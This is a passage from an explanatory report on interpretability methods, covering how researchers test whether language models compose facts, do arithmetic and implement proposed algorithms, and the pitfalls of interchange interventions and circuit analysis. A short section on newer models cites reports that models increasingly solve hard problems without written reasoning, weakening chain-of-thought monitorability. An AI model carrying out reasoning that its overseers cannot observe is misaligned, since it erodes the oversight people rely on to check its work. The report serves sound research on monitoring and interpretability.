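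To swap Texas for California, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which features represented California. They then suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, though the researchers had to activate the features more strongly for some that weren't US states.

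This is good evidence that Haiku can use the middle step. How often it does is much less clear, because the swaps are individual demonstrations, not a success rate measured on a random sample of questions. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from those successes. However, they labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, which makes it harder to fit their explanation to the results.

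How much the chain normally contributes to the answer is also uncertain, because the interventions could be stronger than anything the model does by itself. In another experiment in the same paper, Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Replacing the "antonym" features with "synonym" features made it give a synonym instead in all three languages. But the synonym features had to be set to about four times their normal activation for this to work, and the researchers used six times.

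Attribution graphs also leave out part of the mechanism. They treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. In the antonym prompts, "antonym" features seem to have produced "large" partly by changing where heads attended, but the graph had no connection for this effect. Some agreement between the graph and the interventions is also guaranteed, because the intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which rules out indirect effects before that layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important check.

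### The same question in Llama

Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated the case study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the neuron-based method used to find a small circuit for subject-verb agreement. Using the model's own neurons avoids the errors of a replacement model. The researchers wrote 50 questions about state capitals and ranked the neurons by their contribution to the five highest logits.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and these formed the same six groups as in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The match is a little less striking because the researchers already knew the Haiku result when they chose the neurons by their descriptions. Most of the 257 neurons remain unexplained.

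Steering provides better evidence. The team multiplied each group's activations by a separately chosen number between −4 and 4, which changed the top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state, which would not be expected if the model used a pure shortcut from Dallas.

They also tested one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions, scaling it by factors from 0 to 2. In most cases, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". We would expect this if the model finds the state first and the neuron then helps it get from the state to the capital. But "Texas" is also a natural response to "Dallas", so a model using a shortcut might give that answer too.

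These experiments correspond to the removal column of the table. They scale what is already in the model and don't replace Texas with California, so they don't measure how often swaps succeed. The 50 questions would be enough to measure this, because inserting the state from each question into every other question would give up to 2,450 swaps, all at natural strength.

The months experiment in base Llama 3.1 8B gives clearer evidence about the order of the steps. Arora, Liu and colleagues found that removing the interval between the first two months at layer 15 prevented the answer term from emerging in later layers. If the model had computed the answer independently of the interval, the answer term should still have emerged. When they replaced the final token's activation with only its average and the interval term, accuracy held up until about layer 17 and then fell sharply, at roughly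 the depth where the answer term became sufficient in place of the interval term.

In a control, the prompt contained the same three months but no task. The activations were still organised by the intervals between months, but no longer by the answer. Activations can therefore be organised by interval just because two months occur in the same text.

### Choosing questions that rule out shortcuts

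Researchers can test some of the alternatives without looking inside the model. The basic control is to ask each step separately ("Which state is Dallas in?" and "What is the capital of Texas?"), since a model that doesn't know one of the facts will fail for an uninteresting reason. In 2022, Press and colleagues used this control to define the compositionality gap:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{questions with both steps and the combined answer right}}{\text{questions with both steps right}}.$$

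If a model gets both facts right for 1,000 two-step questions but answers only 600 of those questions correctly, the gap is 40%. Press and colleagues found a gap of about this size in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Larger models got more individual facts right but were no better at combining them, so the gap did not shrink. Letting a model write out its reasoning narrowed the gap.

The gap measures only whether answers are correct, so it can be misleading about how the model computes them. A model can get the combined answer right through a shortcut. It can also find the middle term but still give a wrong answer because the second step fails.

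To remove shortcuts, a researcher can delete part of each question and discard the question if the model still answers correctly. "The capital of the state is" has no city in it, so a correct answer must be a guess. Discarding questions whose first and last terms appear together in the training text also helps. Dallas is a poor example because many documents mention both Dallas and Austin. A small town in Texas would be better. For closed models, researchers must estimate from public text how often the terms appear together.

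Yang and colleagues built a test set along these lines in 2024. Among questions whose separate facts the models could recall, the best models correctly answered about 80% when the middle term was a country but only about 5% when it was a year. So models can combine some facts without shortcuts, but this ability depends on the kind of middle term.

Teaching the model invented facts gives the most control, because the experimenter knows that the two facts never appeared together. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about fictional people. The models could recall each fact, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance at combining two facts learned from separate documents. They succeeded when both facts were in the same document or in the prompt.

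In later experiments by the same group, models could combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining, so the earlier result doesn't show that they can't combine separately learned facts. The control removes shortcuts, but it also changes how the model learns the facts, and facts learned by fine-tuning may be stored in a form that is harder to use in the middle of a computation.

### When the second step comes too late

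Other work in 2024 looked for the point at which two-step questions fail. An earlier study by Yang and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the middle term is Stevie Wonder. In Llama 2 models, they found substantial evidence that the prompt made the middle term's name more readable from the activations, but only moderate evidence that the models then used it. Larger models were better at the first step but not clearly better at the second.

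Biran and colleagues proposed an explanation. A transformer applies its layers in a fixed order, and the layers that can retrieve the second fact may come before the layer where the first step's answer is computed. Suppose layers 10 to 18 turn "Texas" into "Austin", but the model doesn't compute "Texas" until layer 20. The layers needed for the second lookup have already run by then.

They tested this by back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there. For up to 66% of the questions a model had answered wrongly, at least one back-patch produced the right answer. A question counts as a success if any of the many layer combinations works, so this figure is an upper bound on how often a single fixed patch would help. Still, it suggests that many failures happen because the middle term becomes available too late, not because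 the model lacks the knowledge.

This also explains why writing the steps down helps so much. Once the model has written "Texas", the word becomes input to the first layer, so every layer is available for the second step.

### Newer models

The results from 2022 and 2024 understate what current models can do. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported tests that combined facts the models already knew, with no written reasoning allowed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, compared with about 10% and 4% for the much older GPT-4. Gemini's prompts included filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, before the answer. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Filler gives the model more token positions to compute at but no more layers in sequence, so it can't make room for a second step that starts too late. It may let the model try several lookups in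 parallel.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested much harder problems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, including that models write down the reasoning they need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the earlier models AISI tested.

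Part of the improvement seems to come from better pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some architecture changes also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity. It also cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once.

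Biran and colleagues found that the second step can come too late in a model that uses each layer once. This limit is specific to that architecture, and a looped transformer, which reuses its layers, would largely remove it. If the model identifies Texas at the end of one pass, the layers that retrieve its capital are available again in the next, much as if someone had back-patched every activation.

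The newer results therefore show that models can answer much harder questions without writing out their reasoning than earlier results suggested. They provide much less evidence about how the models do it. A mathematics problem that takes a student 40 minutes surely requires a lot of internal computation, but there may be several ways to solve it, and the model need not use the intermediate results that a person would. To test for steps, researchers would need problems with a known intermediate result and would have to swap that result for another inside the model. In a looped model, they would also have to choose which pass to do this on.

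### Arithmetic: many rules of thumb or one procedure

Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't seem to do arithmetic using the procedure taught in school, although step-by-step computation should be easy to find in arithmetic because the intermediate results, such as the carry in 36 + 59, are well defined.

Lindsey and colleagues found two pathways running in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, with a feature for "near 92". The other used a memorised table for last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they pick out 95, because the other numbers that end in 5 are further from 92. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1. They also traced the answer in this longer prompt and found the same two pathways. A model's description of its steps is therefore poor evidence about the steps it took.

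Arora, Wu and colleagues found similar parts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using 10,000 addition problems. For each of the ten last digits, at least one neuron's contribution separated sums ending in that digit from the rest, scoring at least 0.9, or at most 0.1 for neurons that work in reverse (0.5 is chance). To check that the search wouldn't find such neurons for just any pattern, they also looked for ones that track the remainder after dividing by other numbers. Remainders for 3, 7 and 9, which have no special role in decimal arithmetic, scored close to chance. Neurons for the tens digit were less precise and may track the sum's approximate size instead.

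In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues described this kind of mechanism as a "bag of heuristics". They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit it. No single neuron is enough to determine the answer, but the right answer gets the highest logit because it fits the most patterns.

Other studies have found a more unified procedure. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. The transformer represented numbers as angles and added them by combining rotations. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued in 2025 that mid-sized language models add in a similar way, using helical number features. Feucht and colleagues (2026), discussed by Arora, Liu and colleagues, found one base-10 addition mechanism in Llama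 3.1 8B that the model also uses for tasks such as counting forward through the months.

The two descriptions are partly compatible, because Haiku's table of last digits is a heuristic that the model reuses in many contexts. In a list of academic references, for example, the feature for adding 6 and 9 helped the model predict that volume 36 of a journal came out in 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The feature does the same job in different contexts, as compositionality predicts, even if the model's overall method of adding isn't the one taught in school.

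Haiku can also use the result of one step in another. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering "9", but they also fed a second calculation that led to 27. Other features, which detected that the expression had a further step, helped the model use 9 as an intermediate result.

The 1998 result fits both methods, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a 1. A better test would replace the last-digit feature in 36 + 59 with one for digits that don't carry, such as 1 and 2. The answer should become 93 if Haiku combines a last digit with a separate estimate of size, or 83 if it works out the carry from the last digits. Llama 3.1 8B may use both methods, since swapping its supposed carry in the MIB benchmark had the predicted effect in only some cases.

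## When one test assumes the answer to another

The best method for swapping the carry in Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 65% of cases, but it could only find a carry stored along directions in the activations. The failures could mean that Llama doesn't always use a carry, or that it stores one in a form the method can't find. Most of the tests in this report have a similar weakness, because they test one assumption while relying on another.

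### What each test takes for granted

| Test | What it takes for granted | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The researcher has labelled the right feature, and it is linear. | A wrong label makes a linear feature look nonlinear. |
| Steering or erasing at one layer | The concept has one main location. | Another copy takes over, so the direction seems unused. |
| Ablating components one at a time | Interactions are weak. | Self-repair hides a component that matters. |
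| SAE test of sparsity | Activations are sums of directions. | A curved feature looks like several rarer ones. |
| Adding separate effects | The researcher has chosen the right parts and the right scale. | A poor choice of scale creates an interaction. |
| Swapping a middle step | The step has a location and a known form. | A failed swap may have used the wrong place or form. |

These dependencies can make an argument circular. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE, finds that few features are active at a time, builds a small circuit from them and shows that their effects add. All four assumptions seem to hold, but every result depends on the SAE's features, which are directions by design. If the model represents the days of the week as a circle, the SAE might use seven features, one per day. Each feature would be active for about a seventh of the mentions of days, even though the model uses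 the circle for all of them.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange interventions rely on more of these assumptions than most tests do. Let $V$ be an intermediate variable in the proposed algorithm, such as the state in the question about Dallas. An interchange intervention copies the model's supposed value of $V$ from its run on a source input $s$ into its run on a base input $b$.

Since $V$ may not correspond to particular neurons, the researcher first applies an **alignment map** $\phi$, an invertible function that converts the activation $h$ into new coordinates. One block of these, $z_V$, stands for the variable, and $z_{\text{rest}}$ holds everything else. The altered activation is

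$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(z_V(s),\, z_{\text{rest}}(b)\big).$$

**Interchange intervention accuracy** (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the model's answer from $h'$ matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a simple algorithm could record whether the giver is the first or second person named and output the other person. If the first person gives the drink in the source sentence, the swap should change the answer from "Mary" to "John".

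Researchers rarely know $\phi$ in advance. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns it by gradient descent, training the map to make the model's answers match the algorithm's. The search therefore optimises for the result the researcher hopes to find.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some map will always give a perfect IIA if the researcher puts no limit on its complexity. This holds for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

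1. The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. Each input has a different activation, so the map can identify the input, calculate $V$ itself and write the result into $z_V$. After a swap, $z_V$ and $z_{\text{rest}}$ come from different inputs. If no real input has that combination, the map can convert it into any activation, including one that produces the algorithm's answer. In that case the map computes the algorithm, and the network only turns an activation into an answer.

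The theorem doesn't establish whether a researcher could learn such a map from data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They used the algorithm for indirect objects described above and a reversible neural network as the map. IIA was near perfect for untrained models of every size, although these models can't do the task and so don't meet the fifth assumption. A network that has learned nothing can therefore still have near-perfect IIA.

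Flexible maps can also obscure where in a network a computation happens. In another experiment, a small three-layer network received two pairs of objects and computed whether both pairs matched or both differed. Linear maps recovered the comparison within each pair much less accurately in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the comparison happens early. Nonlinear maps recovered it almost perfectly in all three layers. They also exceeded 80% accuracy on an untrained version of the network.

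In practice, not every algorithm was so easy to fit. Even nonlinear maps stayed near 50%, which is chance for a yes/no answer, on an algorithm that simply copied the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to their maps' limited capacity. The map for indirect objects also failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data, as we would expect if it had memorised the training names.

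### What linear maps offer, and what they assume

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem, because a linear function can't act as an arbitrary lookup table. It also gave more sensible results in the largest Pythia model. The most flexible nonlinear map scored near 100% throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

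A researcher who allows only linear maps has assumed linearity. If the search for a variable fails, the variable may be absent, or the model may store it nonlinearly, as in the onion features of small recurrent networks. Nonlinear maps can also find variables stored nonlinearly, but allowing them lets almost any algorithm pass the test. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity. They recommend linear maps where there is already reason to expect a linear representation.

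Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but not the conclusion that explanations of this kind are empty. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, but they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on untested inputs. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on new variants of a task. They know of no case in which a pretrained language model stores such a variable nonlinearly, although most searches have looked only for linear ones.

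This reply gives researchers something to test, and the failure on new names shows that the test can expose a bad map. But success on new inputs isn't enough either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that even a linear map can connect two things that the model keeps separate.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, $g$, is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and later layers ignore it. The second, $n$, makes the model say "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $n = -1$ for both. Now let the map's new coordinates be $g$ and $n - g$:

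- "The man" becomes (−1, 0) and "the woman" becomes (1, −2).
- Putting the woman's first coordinate into the man's activation gives (1, 0).
- Converting back gives $g = 1$ and $n = 0 + 1 = 1$, so the model says "are".

The swap makes gender appear to control whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses gender for this. In Pythia-1B, a learned map produced the same effect on held-out sentences.

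The follow-up also tested the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations of the activation space did not control it reliably, but adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates did. Two checks suggest that the map had not found a carry the model uses. The researchers moved activations to different points in the plane of those two coordinates. One direction separated problems with a carry from those without, but the answer changed when activations moved along the perpendicular direction. By contrast, in subject-verb agreement, a genuine case, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

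They then removed the whole plane. Llama's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. The plane could still play a larger role if backup components compensated for its removal. But in a further test, they could also use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which no ordinary method of carrying would do. The 65% in the benchmark came from a more restricted kind of map, so this result doesn't show that the figure is spurious, but it does mean that a successful carry swap needs a removal test as well.

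### More than one explanation can fit

Choosing a suitable map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

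As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced this number, though adding more than four gates made no clear further difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts partly reflect an easy test. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, and a circuit passed if it gave the right answers by itself, whether or not the full network needed it. Méloux and colleagues consider several stricter criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate in their experiments. Researchers could also require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states, include a justification for every part it leaves out, or pass several independent tests.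 Alternatively, they could give up uniqueness and require only that an explanation let them predict and control the model's behaviour.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit the evidence. The tests may be too weak to tell a true explanation from a false one, in which case researchers should restrict which explanations they allow. Or the network may contain several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour. In that case, more than one explanation is right, and targeted interventions can show how each mechanism contributes.

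Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found some evidence of such alternatives in language models. The experiment used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 selected neurons often made a model prefer the middle term (Simba) to the right answer (Scar). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of those neurons. Where replacing all 12 had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Such pairs were more common when the model had only a slight preference for the right answer, perhaps because a smaller change was enough to reverse it. These results show that either subset can change the answer, but they don't establish that either normally computes it.

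Different circuits may also implement the same mechanism in different parts of a model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in how researchers evaluate circuits and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Researchers should therefore test each circuit on the inputs used to find the other before treating the two as rival explanations.

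### Stating the assumptions

If the data don't distinguish between explanations, the choice rests on assumptions that readers need to see. In May 2026, Lin and Liu followed their audit of ten papers with a larger one, in which two people coded 30 interpretability papers. They found no sections that stated the assumptions behind a causal claim. They also counted the papers that used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without saying what would have to be true for the score to support it. There were 19 to 26 of these, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

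The larger audit is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The original audit searched the main texts, but it covered ten hand-picked papers. Together, the audits show that the omission occurs in prominent work, but they don't establish how common it is.

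Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the method that is supposed to justify it.
3. List the assumptions, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, or say what result would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption is false.

Their example is the IOI circuit, where the list would include the assumption that the circuit contains every relevant pathway. The circuit failed Wang and colleagues' own test of that assumption, and a numbered list would have made the failure easier to see.

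### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Palumbo and colleagues propose a stricter standard for the explanation itself. The researcher writes it as a program with one step for each part of the network, along with functions that translate activations into the program's symbols and back. The program then has to meet four conditions, each within a stated error rate:

| | Internal states agree | Final answer stays the same |
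|---|---|---|
| One step of the program, starting from the network's own state | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps up to that point, starting from the input | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

The bottom row is necessary because small errors in separate steps can build up. The left column covers something that IIA misses, since IIA compares only final answers. Palumbo and colleagues studied a small transformer that judges whether a logical formula can be true, and in their results, comparing only answers would favor the less accurate description of the neurons. They explained 34 neurons by which assignments of true and false to the variables activate them. A simple set of descriptions got the neurons' on/off states wrong for up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for a more complex set. But putting the simple descriptions into the model changed at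 most 0.3% of its answers, compared with 1.3% for the complex ones.

This standard doesn't avoid the non-linear representation dilemma, because the translation functions could also be lookup tables. One function could identify the input and run the program on it, and the other could choose any activation that leads to the right answer. Under assumptions like those of the theorem, any program that gives the same answers as the network could then meet all four conditions. Palumbo and colleagues used simple translations, such as thresholds and linear maps, which make this much less likely.

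The result also depends on the definition of agreement. For a network that adds modulo 113, one intermediate step matched perfectly when states with the same later effects counted as equal. When the test instead compared values rounded to one decimal place, the states disagreed on essentially every input.

### Whether large models have simple mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that better tests will help much. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. A large model's weights can take up terabytes. If a paragraph could explain them, they argue, a much smaller model could probably do the same job. A short explanation will also leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. They cite a months-long study of Chinchilla,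 a 70-billion-parameter model, which found components that worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

Some researchers would rather study models from the top down, by finding and adjusting representations of traits such as honesty. But this approach commonly uses directions in the activations, so it needs the same tests for linearity and side effects.

The best reply is that an explanation doesn't have to describe the whole model. Geiger and colleagues argue that computational explanations are useful because they describe an ability compactly at a higher level and predict how it extends to new cases. Meteorologists explain storms through parts like fronts and areas of low pressure, without tracking every molecule. A short explanation can also reveal an unusual case, as the circuit for closing nested lists did.

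That circuit came from a small model trained to be sparse, so it is weak evidence about how often this will work in the largest models. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression is a convincing reason to doubt that a large model has a short and complete explanation. For a single behaviour, a size curve can help decide whether the objection holds. If even good searches find no faithful circuit until they include most of the model, the objection is probably right about that behaviour, at least in the units tested.

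### A working order

To avoid circular reasoning, it makes sense to begin with tests that assume little and add assumptions only after testing them:

1. **Fix the claim.** Choose the observable, inputs, tolerance and most flexible permitted map before looking at the results.
2. **Patch whole components.** Patching entire heads and layers doesn't assume that features are directions. Test both removal and restoration, on groups of components as well as single ones.
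3. **Test interactions.** If they are large, rank groups of components instead of adding up individual scores.
4. **Test directions.** Compare each direction with random ones and with patching the whole activation. If only the whole activation works, the information may be there in another form.
5. **Test sparsity.** Compare the SAE with partly random ones, and run the model with and without the reconstruction error. Treat the pieces of a curved feature as one feature when counting how often it is active.
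6. **Swap middle steps.** Start with a simple map. Repeat the search on an untrained network and with a deliberately wrong algorithm, such as a carry that adds 7. Then try new names or numbers, and remove the coordinates that the search found.
7. **Repeat the location test.** If later tests suggest better units than heads or layers, check whether the behaviour is still local in those units.

An untrained network is an easy control to beat because it lacks everything that training provides. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests using partly trained checkpoints and networks with only one block randomised as controls. A checkpoint from just before the model learned the task would be especially useful, since it can already process language.

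The replacement values need a control as well. Yavuz found that setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other questions about capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign of information about the particular city, and a comparison with random neurons alone would not have revealed this.

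A report of the results should let a reader see which assumptions went into each test:

| Field | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether it is causal, and which assumptions it needs |
| Setting | Model, checkpoint, layers, token positions, inputs and intervention sizes |
| Measurement | Observable, replacement values and method of averaging |
| Form | Units, type of map and the map's complexity |
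| Search | Number of options tried, and the data used for selection and testing |
| Result | Effect, tolerance, uncertainty and worst cases |
| Controls | The same score for random parts, untrained networks and false algorithms |
| Alternatives | Other explanations that passed, and where their predictions differ |
| Failure | What would refute the claim, and what remains if an assumption is false |

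For the carry in Llama, the "controls" row would include the shifts by amounts other than 10, and the "result" row would include the 0.3-point drop in accuracy after removing the plane. A reader who saw only the successful swaps could easily conclude that researchers had found the carry.
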